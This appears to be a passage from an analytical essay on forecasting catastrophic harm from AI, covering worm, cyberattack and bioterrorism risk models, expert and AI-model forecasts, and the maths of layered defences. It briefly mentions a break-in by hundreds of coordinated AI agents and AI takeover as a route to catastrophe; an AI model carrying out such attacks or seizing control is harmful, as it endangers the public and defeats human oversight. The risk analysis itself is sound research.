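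Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude, but Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three. They also assumed that real queries resemble the test queries. Determined attackers learn from their failures and change what they do, so the forecasts suit growth in ordinary use better than growth in attacks.

### Whether effort is growing exponentially

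The most quoted evidence is the number of incidents added each year to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual count stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. At the latest growth rate, it would double every 19 months.

That is a poor measure of attacker effort. Editors review each case by hand, and coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent events. An OECD monitor that automatically collects news reports in many languages averaged 326 incidents a month over six months, nearly as many as the database recorded in all of 2025. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database probably undercounts incidents, that its editors keep revising past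 years, and that there is no agreed standard for a "serious" one. If the share of incidents that reach the database had risen from 10% to 15.5%, that would explain the whole increase from 2024 to 2025.

Many of the incidents aren't attacks either. The collection includes US prisons using AI to monitor inmates' calls, for instance. It also leaves out most failed attempts, which a forecaster needs to estimate a.

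Murray and colleagues come closer to measuring attempts. Their models generally suggest that AI increases the number of attacks, most of all in phishing and data theft, but that the AI of late 2025 slightly reduced the number of espionage attacks by the most capable state attackers. The number of attempts per actor was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models, and the reasons given included the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. However, AI-simulated experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine models. On the ninth, human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities, and the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The models also compare levels of AI capability rather than years, so they give no doubling time.

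The better argument for exponential growth is that AI agents can replace human labour. An attacker who can hand all the work to agents can make as many attempts as the budget allows:

attempts = budget / cost per attempt

If the cost per attempt halves every year, the same criminals can double their number of attempts each year on a constant budget. The Hugging Face break-in showed that hundreds of agents can take part in one attack. But copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses, so a thousand of them may fail for the same reason. The agents in the break-in also exchanged messages, so they were more like one large attempt than hundreds of independent ones. Some of their effort therefore belongs in t rather than a in the formula.

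Attacker effort can stop growing well before capability does. Attackers can make more attempts as long as the cost per attempt keeps falling, but after that they need more money or computing power. Effort also depends on people's willingness to attack. Cheaper attacks may persuade some hesitant people, but fear of arrest doesn't decline exponentially, and each extra attempt is another chance of getting caught.

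Physical work sets a firmer limit. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, hypothetical experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answered requests a day, because other parts of the attempt take up the rest of the day. Suppose an attempt takes ten months, four of them in a laboratory. An AI that did everything else instantly would cut it to four months, so the same person could make at most two and a half times as many attempts. Any further increase in attempts would need more people or automated laboratories.

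## From capability and effort to damage

More capable AI and more attempts cause harm only if an attack succeeds. Forecasters estimate this harm with risk models, which multiply estimates of who would attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage each success does. Published models cover computer worms, nine kinds of cyberattack, and bioterrorism by individuals. Each estimates the yearly risk at a stated level of AI and contains no growth rate, so a growth forecast mostly determines when that risk begins.

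### The worm model

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five groups, from lone hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group they estimate capability, the chance that a member could build a data-destroying worm within a year, and willingness, the chance that at least one member would release it. Multiplying the two gives the group's chance of attacking, pᵢ. The chance of at least one attack in a year is:

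P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The expected yearly damage is P times the damage from one attack. In the survey-based results, the damage from one attack ranges from $1 billion to $150 billion and doesn't change as AI improves. The calculation includes only the first major attack because that attack could make later ones less likely by prompting better security, or more likely by inspiring imitators.

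The main obstacle to a devastating worm, in their view, is writing elite exploits, the code that breaks into systems. In their scenario, AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write them. Growth in AI capability therefore raises the capability factor, but its effect on the total depends on the rest of the formula.

Halstead and Righetti's median estimates show this. Without better AI, they give a moderately skilled lone hacker a 0.1% chance of being able to write an elite exploit and an 8% chance of being able to do the remaining work on a worm. With their figures for the other groups, P comes to about 4% a year. If AI raises the 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else, P rises only to about 6%, because most of these hackers still can't finish the worm. If AI also raises the 8% to 50%, P reaches about 14%.

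At $50 billion per attack, better exploits alone would add about $0.8 billion a year in expected damage, and help with the whole worm would add about $5 billion. The published estimate is an extra $1–10 billion a year. That range makes more sense if AI helps with several steps or several groups, and Halstead and Righetti do expect an AI that writes strong exploits to be good at the other programming too. (Multiplying medians is cruder than the simulations they ran, so these figures only illustrate how the model behaves.)

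The model has no separate factor for the number of attackers, though its developers now think it probably should. Their survey estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled lone hackers, so a quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. But the formula treats 25% as the chance that the whole group is capable. If ten of these hackers were willing to attack and each had an independent 25% chance of being capable, the chance that at least one could do it would be 94%. The model may therefore understate the effect of a skill spreading through a large group.

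### Disagreement about the attackers

Thirteen superforecasters answered both rounds of the survey, but the number of experts fell from eight to four. The second round produced these median estimates of willingness, shown beside the authors' own:

| Attackers | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
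| State teams of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State teams of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Halstead and Righetti, the superforecasters and the experts all agree that some lone hacker would release a destructive worm if he could. They disagree about whether criminal gangs and states, which already have much of the necessary skill, would do so. Before any improvement in AI, the formula gives a yearly chance of a major worm of about 4% using Halstead and Righetti's median estimates of capability and willingness, 26% using the superforecasters' and 38% using the experts'. For comparison, two worms between 2009 and 2025 each cost at least $1 billion, which Halstead and Righetti convert to about 13% a year.

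When the survey asked directly about a worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026, respondents gave lower estimates. The median expert's estimate was about 12% without better AI and 41% with it, and the median superforecaster's was about 5% and 15%, which is the rough tripling in the report's headline.

The survey also asked about the combined yearly damage from all data-destroying worms. The experts' median estimate rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the superforecasters' from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible, because past worms imply only about $1 billion a year. The three- to fivefold increase could still be right if respondents overstated the damage by the same factor in both scenarios, though the dollar figures would be too high.

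### Nine models linked to test scores

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general procedure. A forecaster chooses a scenario, breaks it into steps, estimates the risk without AI, and then asks experts how each part of that estimate would change if AI reached a given score on a test. The risk is the frequency of attempts multiplied by their chance of success and by the harm from a successful attempt.

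Murray and colleagues' nine cyberattack models split attack frequency into the number of actors and the attempts per actor, and measure AI capability by scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI with different benchmark scores would change each factor, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates. AI-simulated experts did the same for the other eight. Each estimate includes a best guess and a range, and a simulation draws from those ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

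In seven of the nine models, expected damage is higher with the AI of late 2025 than with little or no AI. It rises significantly again if AI can reliably solve every benchmark task. No single factor dominates, so small gains in several factors can multiply into a large increase in damage. If AI raised the number of actors, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per success by 50% each, expected damage would rise to about five times its original level, while someone who tracked only the success rate would expect a 50% increase.

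Growth enters these models through the benchmark scores. A forecaster who predicts when AI will reach a certain score can use the model to estimate the damage at that date. But scores can't go above 100%, so once AI reaches that limit, the modelled damage stays constant however much AI improves. This plateau is a limit of the tests and isn't evidence about attackers. The human experts also disagreed more about the effects of AI that could solve harder tasks, so the estimates are least certain for the more capable AI that forecasters care about most.

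Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact figures for decisions, and that warning also applies to any forecast built on them. Their approach makes errors easier to find, however. The methodology paper suggests that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real-world damage doesn't change, its builders should review the model. There are few data so far on harm that AI has demonstrably caused, so this check will become more useful later.

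### The bioterrorism model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. In the main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people plan attacks. Without further precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%. That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

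The expected death toll is an average. In almost every year nobody would die from such an attack, but the model estimates that an epidemic could kill 2.5 million people. The yearly chance is also very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The increase comes mostly from the number of people who could carry out an attack. After excluding those whom the authorities would probably stop, Righetti estimates that this pool grows from 89,000 to 981,000. The model also doubles the small chance that a capable person without a biology doctorate would try. The chance that an attack starts an epidemic stays at about 20%, and the number of deaths if it does stays the same too. (The published inputs are rounded and don't multiply out exactly to the published totals.)

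The date when AI reaches this level determines how many years of the higher risk fall within a forecast. If AI stays at the lower level for the next ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic is about 1.5%. If it reaches the higher level today, the chance is about 10%, and if it does so in five years, about 6%. A five-year delay therefore cuts the ten-year risk by less than half if AI would otherwise have reached the higher level today, but by about three quarters if it would otherwise have done so in five years.

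### How the arrival date changes the total

If a capability adds a constant amount L to expected damage each year, and becomes widely available at time t*, the extra damage by a later date T is:

extra damage = L × (T − t*)

The growth rate affects only t*, the crossing date of an ordinary threshold model.

The worm survey's medians for t*, which Halstead and Righetti now consider too late, were 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters. (That is the summary's version. The body of the same report gives 2032 and 2030.) Suppose the extra damage is $3 billion a year, a figure within their range, and compare the survey's dates with arrival at the start of 2027:

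| Arrival at the start of | Years of extra risk by the end of 2032 | Extra expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2 | $6 billion |
| 2029 | 4 | $12 billion |
| 2027 | 6 | $18 billion |

Each year of earlier arrival adds $3 billion in damage. Suppose the capability was six doublings away at the start of 2026. The three dates then correspond to doubling times of 10, 6 and 2 months. Shortening the doubling time from 10 months to 2 makes growth five times as fast and triples the damage. In the earlier five-year hazard example, shortening the doubling time from 12 months to 4 raised the chance of catastrophe from 4% to almost 100%. The worm example is much less sensitive to the growth rate because the yearly damage stops growing once the capability arrives.

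The total depends more on the size of the yearly damage than on the arrival date. With arrival in 2029, the published range of $1–10 billion a year gives a total of $4–40 billion. That is a tenfold spread, compared with a threefold spread in the totals across the three dates.

The simple multiplication also assumes that the first attack doesn't affect the likelihood of later attacks or the damage they do. If the $3 billion a year comes from an extra 10% annual chance of a $30 billion attack, counting only the first attack lowers the six-year total from $18 billion to about $14 billion. The two-year total falls only from $6 billion to $5.7 billion.

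"Arrival" also needs a precise definition, because the worm scenario assumes a model that anyone can download and that has no safeguards. If an AI company reaches the capability in 2027 but an unrestricted model of equal ability appears only in 2029, the 2029 row is closer to the scenario. Forecasters who date arrival by the most advanced company models will tend to predict the damage too early, unless somebody steals or misuses those models first.

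### Why damage may level off

After the threshold, AI can keep improving exponentially while damage grows slowly or stops growing.

Some of the factors are probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. In the worm model, it is already almost certain that at least one lone hacker would attack if able, so that probability can barely rise. The model's median estimates imply a chance of a first attack of roughly 4% a year, which can rise at most 24-fold, or fewer than five doublings.

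There could be more than one attack a year. Halstead and Righetti use a dataset of worms that hit many companies and, according to some public source, caused more than $800 million in damage. They distrust the damage claims but think the dataset shows a real trend in the number of attacks. It lists 13 worms between 1999 and 2004, when lone hackers could still write them. The yearly counts were 1, 1, 4, 0, 5 and 2. Six years is a short record, and most of those worms didn't destroy data, but the counts show no sign that attacks keep doubling once many people can launch them.

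Attackers also hold back for reasons unrelated to skill. A global worm, for example, is often a bad way to make money. The criminal group behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million machines but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had attracted too much attention from the global cybersecurity community. WannaCry, apparently an attempt to raise money for North Korea, brought in only about $250,000 in ransom payments, partly because of errors in its code. North Korea has since made far more from targeted thefts.

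Targets change too, even if defenders have no AI. Once software makers know about a weakness, they can release a patch, an update that removes it. After a wave of attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, administrators had patched more than 92% of the servers within 23 days of the update's release. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the hacking tools leaked in April 2017 would have been useful for a major worm for only about three months. Attackers therefore need new exploits to keep causing damage, and working exploits don't simply accumulate, even if the number found doubles each year.

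In bioterrorism, somebody still has to do the laboratory work. In Righetti's scenario, only about 11% of science and engineering graduates could make the virus, even with AI coaching. Better coaching would raise that share, but only about ninefold at most, because it can't exceed 100%. Better advice from AI also doesn't automatically make an attack more likely to start an epidemic.

Risk can be high even if it has a ceiling. Righetti's model also includes about 200 million people without relevant degrees, of whom only about 1% could make the virus in the scenario. If everyone in the model could make it, the rounded inputs would imply an epidemic every few years. Physical obstacles may keep the real risk far below that level, but the finite number of people would not by itself.

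### When damage could grow faster than capability

The argument for faster growth is that AI can increase several factors at once. If the number of actors, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per success each double every two years, expected damage doubles every six months. After four years it would be 256 times as high, compared with four times if only the success rate had grown.

The published models give some support for this. In Righetti's model, the pool of capable people grows elevenfold in a single step. In a worse scenario, where AI also helps to identify dangerous viruses, expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 50,000. Murray and colleagues include target uplift, which raises the damage per successful attack because the victims are larger.

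The worm model keeps damage per attack fixed, so it may underestimate the damage. Some survey respondents pointed out that less skilled attackers are more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because they aim their attacks poorly. A substantial part of NotPetya's damage may have been accidental, even though the Russian state was behind it. The model also leaves out worms that rewrite themselves after release, which could be harder to stop.

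These effects make the growth rate much more important. Suppose the extra worm damage is again $3 billion in the first year but doubles every year instead of staying constant. The total by the end of 2032 is $9 billion for arrival in 2031, $45 billion for 2029 and $189 billion for 2027. The total for the earliest date is now 21 times the total for the latest, compared with 3 times before.

More than half of the $189 billion falls in 2032, when expected damage reaches $96 billion. That would take about two $50 billion worms in one year, and no past worm has done that much damage. The history of worms gives some reason to expect attackers, targets or both to change before then. If annual damage stopped doubling once it reached $24 billion, the total for arrival in 2027 would fall to $93 billion, but the totals for the two later dates would stay the same.

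## Calibrating the size of the danger

A growth rate describes how fast danger rises but not how large it is at the start. The five-year example assumed a starting hazard of 0.1% a year. Forecasters can set the level by asking experts, by scaling up from smaller losses, or by reasoning from the absence of a catastrophe so far. Gan, for instance, relied on judgement by fitting a hazard to the AI Futures Project's 75%.

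### Asking experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, from cyberattacks to unemployment. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the period to September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy.

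Assuming companies and governments add no new protections, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective protections, their estimates for both fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

Those 18 figures don't combine into one overall probability, because the categories overlap, the outcomes probably correlate, and nobody asked the experts for a joint probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more.

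The figures are also averages, which a few very worried people can raise. If nine people answer 1% and a tenth answers 90%, the average is about 10% and the median is 1%. An expert with no idea who divided the points evenly among the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, so 21% is less striking than it looks. The panel's answers for the top risks did lean towards greater harm than an even split, so they weren't pure guesswork. Saeri and colleagues describe the values as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

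The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of forecasters and checks their accuracy, asks about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It used this definition in its survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran in May and June 2026. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), a dashboard launched that September, shows what four leading AI models predict for a similar event. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives both sets of figures.

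| Source | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | One risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable harm to society | September 2030 | Up to 21.5% per risk (average expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 | 0.3% / 2% (median expert) |
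| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | End of 2030 / end of 2050 | 0.47% / 6% (median of four AI models) |

The 21.5% and 0.3% forecasts have nearly the same deadline and differ by a factor of about 70, but the two panels needn't disagree. The 0.3% is for the death of ten per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people. That is 800 times the other panel's threshold, and financial damage doesn't count towards it. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an undated LessWrong post, reports a forecast that more closely matches the Delphi definition. Users of the prediction market Manifold gave a 32% chance of a disaster before 2030 with at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage attributable to AI. The post suggests the number is high partly because economic damage alone is enough. A loss of $100 billion would be about ten times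 the damage from NotPetya and is much easier to imagine than a million deaths.

The expert panel's figures imply a hazard of about 0.07% a year until the end of 2030, 0.09% a year from then until 2050, and 0.06% a year from then until 2100, given a 5% risk by 2100. These rates are rough because the median expert for one date may not be the median for another. They are close to the starting level in the five-year example, but show almost no growth. The experts think faster AI progress is more dangerous. Their median for 2030 is 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans. But even the rapid scenario implies a roughly constant 0.2% a year until 2050.

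The AI models, by contrast, gave a 0.01% chance of catastrophe in the next 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030, which fits a hazard that doubles about every eight months. If it kept doubling at that rate, a catastrophe would become more likely than not by late 2035. But they gave only 6% by 2050, which implies that the hazard stops growing around 2030. Their implied hazard for the 2030s and 2040s, about 0.3% a year, depends almost entirely on this unstated end to exponential growth.

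More discussion doesn't necessarily bring experts closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate in 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, on whether it would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, though each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Their estimates of the chance that AI would do some kind of severe harm within a thousand years were fairly close, at 30% and 40%, so much of the dispute was about timing. The study also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could narrow the gap between the groups, but the answer to one of the best would close only about 5% of it.

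A good track record isn't enough to decide which group to trust. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, acknowledges limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to AI or to very distant events. The AI models on AIRO have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI forecasters match the best humans on ordinary questions, but treats their accuracy on less ordinary ones as an open problem.

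### Scaling up from smaller losses

Harford, writing in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, sees an advantage in also forecasting smaller harms, which people can observe and which might tell us something about larger ones. On AIRO, AI models forecast harms ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of humanity. They estimate the total harm from AI-related incidents, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. The total includes deaths, illness and economic damage, with 100,000 deaths treated as equivalent to $220 billion. Because the harm is cumulative, many small incidents can together reach a level that none would reach alone, so a higher total doesn't by itself mean that one enormous disaster is more likely.

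To get from small events to large ones, a forecaster needs to know how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. A common assumption is a power law. If R(s) is the yearly rate of events that cause damage of at least s, the rate for a larger amount x is:

R(x) = R(s) × (x/s)^(−α)

Suppose an event costing at least $1 billion happens once a year. If α is 1, one costing at least $1 trillion happens once in 1,000 years. If α is 0.5, it happens about once in 32 years, and if α is 1.5, about once in 32,000. We can't distinguish between these cases from a short record. For example, 13 large worms are listed for 1999 to 2004. If the true α were 1, an estimate from 13 events could easily fall anywhere between 0.45 and 1.55.

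This method also requires that the same kind of process produce small and large losses, with no limit on size between them and no separate process that produces only large ones. The records must be reasonably complete. AI must raise the rates of small and large events in the same proportion, or the past ratio between them will not hold in the future.

The expert panel's answers suggest that its members don't think of an AI catastrophe as a scaled-up accident. They gave 62% to an event with at least 50 deaths (or $100 billion in damage) by 2050 and 2% to one that kills a tenth of humanity. If we count only deaths for the smaller event, these figures imply an α of about 0.23, so a death toll ten times as high would be a little over half as likely. That would be an extremely heavy tail for accidents. The answers make more sense if the experts have a separate route to catastrophe in mind, such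 as an AI takeover, in which case a record of small accidents would be little help in estimating its likelihood.

Past losses are more useful for ordinary cybercrime, where forecasters can also use them to test the assumed growth. The Forecasting Research Institute cites losses reported to the FBI of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, a doubling time of about 35 months. If AI capability doubled every 7 months over the same period, this growth in losses implies an exponent *a* of about 0.2 under the power rule for converting capability into hazard.

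With that exponent, the five-year chance of catastrophe in the earlier example falls from 27% to 1%. The FBI's total is weak evidence about catastrophes, because it includes much fraud unrelated to AI and reporting rates may change over time. But a forecaster who sets *a* to 1 should have some reason to think that catastrophic harm responds five times as strongly to capability as these losses have.

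Experts don't expect that kind of growth in cybercrime either. Their median forecasts for reported losses in 2031 are $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Estimates of the level of damage can also differ depending on whether they come from judgement or past losses. Respondents to the worm survey put yearly damage at ten or more times what past worms imply.

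### Reasoning from a clean record

No AI catastrophe has occurred on the scale of any of these forecasts. How strongly this suggests that the hazard is low depends on the growth law.

If the hazard has been constant at λ a year, the chance of N years without a catastrophe is e^(−λN). This falls below 5% when λN exceeds ln 20, or about 3. So with 95% confidence, the yearly rate is at most about:

λ = 3/N

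Widely used AI chatbots have existed for almost four years. Four years without a catastrophe put the upper limit on the rate of catastrophe at 0.75 a year, which rules out very little. Lowering that limit to 0.001 a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Now suppose the hazard has always grown exponentially at rate g, and equals λ today. Adding up the hazard over the whole past gives λ/g. Over the next doubling time it grows from λ to 2λ, and adding it up gives:

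(2λ − λ)/g = λ/g

The next doubling period contains as much cumulative hazard as all of history. Given a clean record, we can be 95% confident that the past cumulative hazard was at most 3. The next doubling period could therefore also contain a hazard of 3, which would mean a 95% chance of catastrophe. This bound doesn't depend on N, so it will be the same after another clean doubling period.

The contrast is sharper if we start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of catastrophe as equally plausible before looking at the record. If the hazard is constant, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 1/(N + 1) after N years without one, or 20% after four years. If the hazard has always grown exponentially, the chance in the next doubling period is 50%, because that period contains as much total hazard as the entire past. The chance over the next 12 months is therefore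 50% if the hazard doubles every year, 70% if it doubles every 7 months, and 88% if it doubles every 4 months.

None of these numbers is suitable as a forecast. They are high mainly because a uniform prior gives a rate between 5 and 6 catastrophes a year as much weight as a rate between 0 and 1. A prior that strongly favours low rates (with a density proportional to λ^(−0.9)) lowers the 20% and 50% to about 2% and 7%. A forecaster who initially expected about 0.1% a year, with a moderate spread around it, and assumed a constant hazard would still expect almost exactly that after four years without a catastrophe, because the result of such a short record depends mostly on the prior.

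Whether an AI catastrophe has already happened also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports on a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism that counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. As of October 2026, the article treats the first such attack as still to come. But Saeri and colleagues raised their financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because existing estimates already put the yearly damage from some AI risks above $10 billion. The absence of past cases may be even less informative about human extinction, since no one would be alive to observe it.

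### The case against putting a number on extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any of these methods can produce a usable probability of human extinction. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished with a new preface in 2026, starts from the premise that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that a forecaster whose number shapes policy has to be able to justify it to a sceptic, and they see only three ways to do so.

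An inductive estimate needs a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers have a good one, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past data they use. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that none of these events helps us estimate either. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but consider extinction by AI far more unusual than even the most unusual political events.

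A deductive estimate needs a theory reliable enough to calculate from. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact this way because the system is purely physical. No such theory exists for how people and AI systems will behave.

That leaves subjective estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting numbers on vague intuitions and fears makes them look rigorous. Checking such estimates against results is nearly impossible when the probabilities are small. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of a hundred independent events whose true probability is 0.01%, overestimating each by a factor of 100. There is a 99% chance that none of them happens, but there would be a 37% chance of the same result if the forecaster were right, so the error could easily go unnoticed.

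Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the enormous spread of predictions as a sign that the people making them are clueless (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, The Irish Times, 2026).

The usual reply is that governments and companies have to decide whether to act, whatever the state of the evidence. Someone who refuses to give a probability still behaves as if it were high or low, and nobody can criticise an unstated estimate. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author complains that some aggregate forecasts differ by more than a factor of ten, but still gives a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while calling the estimate poorly thought out and weakly endorsed.

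The reply is right that writing numbers down is useful. Without explicit figures, nobody could notice that the AI models' forecasts on AIRO imply rapid growth until 2030 and none afterwards. But the reply doesn't answer the political premise. A 50% estimate that its own author barely endorses is a terrible justification for a law, even if it is useful as a statement of opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to recognise that these probabilities come from no validated method. They don't ask people to stop using probabilities, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

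Policy may not always need a precise figure. One sceptic in the debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organised thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same response as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. That reasoning works for precautions with few downsides, but people will reasonably ask which number is right when a precaution, such as restricting open models, has large downsides.

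Parts of the objection are much weaker for smaller catastrophes. The inductive premise mostly fails for a $10 billion worm, because past worms are a reasonable reference class and attackers' motives are familiar. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, long-standing critics of environmental doom forecasts, argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. The subjective premise also weakens, because forecasters can build a track record by predicting frequent events. For example, the institute's experts forecast that the FBI will report $25 billion or $31 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026, depending on how fast AI progresses, and people can compare those figures with the actual total within a year or so.

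The risk of events in between is harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Biology limits the harm such an attack could do, and natural epidemics provide evidence of how disease spreads, but past attacks offer little guidance on how often anyone would try and succeed.

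No theory lets anyone calculate how often people will attack, which is a problem for forecasts of danger of any size. The political premise also applies to all of these forecasts, though under it a forecast that supports only cheap measures has to meet a lower standard.

Growth in attackers' capability makes even a good reference class less informative. If capability doubles every four months, a record that ended two years ago describes attackers with one sixty-fourth of today's capability. A forecaster can correct for this only by assuming how much harm each doubling adds, so the estimate of today's danger also depends on the uncertain growth assumption.

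## When protection grows as well

The calculations so far mostly held protection fixed while danger grew. But companies patch their software and researchers look for ways to make AI safer, and better AI can help with both. If protection also grows exponentially, the two growth rates partly or wholly cancel.

### The difference between two growth rates

Let g be the rate at which the hazard would grow if nobody improved any defences. Let protection be the number by which defences divide that hazard, and let it grow at rate d. The hazard at time t is then:

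λ(t) = λ₀e^(gt) / e^(dt) = λ₀e^((g − d)t)

If g is larger than d, the hazard still grows exponentially, but more slowly. If g and d are equal, the hazard stays at λ₀. If d is larger, the hazard shrinks, and its total over the whole future is only λ₀/(d − g). The table uses invented growth rates and the same starting hazard as before, 0.1% a year.

| Danger doubles every | Protection doubles every | Resulting hazard | P within 5 years |
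|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Never | Doubles every 4 months | Almost 100% |
| 4 months | 6 months | Doubles every 12 months | 4% |
| 4 months | 4.5 months | Doubles every 36 months | 0.9% |
| 4 months | 3.6 months | Halves every 36 months | 0.3% |
| 12 months | 36 months | Doubles every 18 months | 2% |

The five-year risk in the third row is about half that in the last row, even though danger grows three times as fast. In the fourth row, the risk over all future time is only 0.4%, even though danger doubles every four months.

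The difference between g and d is harder to estimate than either rate. In the third row, if protection grew 10% more slowly, the hazard would double every 20 months instead of every 36. Forecasters can learn something about g from the METR and AISI capability trends, but those trends don't measure d.

### Layers of defence

Defenders can keep up with exponential growth in attacks without exponential effort, at least in a simple model from Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. A network has n layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions, and an attack has to get through all of them. If each layer independently fails with probability p, one attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is:

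L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When L is small, this rearranges to N ≈ L/pⁿ. The number of attacks a defender can face at a fixed risk therefore rises exponentially with the number of layers.

In Lohn's example, ten layers face five attacks, and the defender wants at most a 0.1% chance of a breach. The network meets that standard if each layer fails no more than 43% of the time. Adding an eleventh layer multiplies the number of attacks the network can face at the same risk by 1/0.43, or about 2.3. If attacks double every year, the defender needs a new layer about every 1.2 years (log₂ 2.3). If they double every four months, the defender needs one about every five months.

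Adding one layer a year makes d equal to ln(1/0.43), or 0.84 a year, so protection doubles about every ten months. Going from five attacks to five million at the same risk takes about 17 more layers, for a total of 27. Lohn describes this as a small increase, which is debatable because each layer may cost money, slow things down or annoy users.

Better layers also help. With ten layers, cutting each one's failure rate from 43% to 40% offsets a doubling of attacks. But if better AI helps attackers raise that rate from 43% to 50%, a breach becomes about 4.5 times as likely. Greater skill has a much larger effect than greater effort, which only increases the number of attacks, N, because skill increases the failure rate, p, and the formula takes p to the nth power.

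AI could also make both attackers and defenders faster. Some defences only delay an intruder until somebody notices. If both sides speed up equally, a single attack is no more likely to succeed, but attackers can make more attacks in the same period. A few extra layers of defence offset that increase too.

### Attackers that learn

An ordinary worm repeats one technique, so a defence that stops it once usually stops it every time. Independent attacks are more dangerous than that, and attacks that learn from each other are worse still. Lohn considers an attacker who, after beating a layer once, can beat it every time. On average, the number of failed attempts before this attacker gets through every layer is:

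n(1 − p)/p

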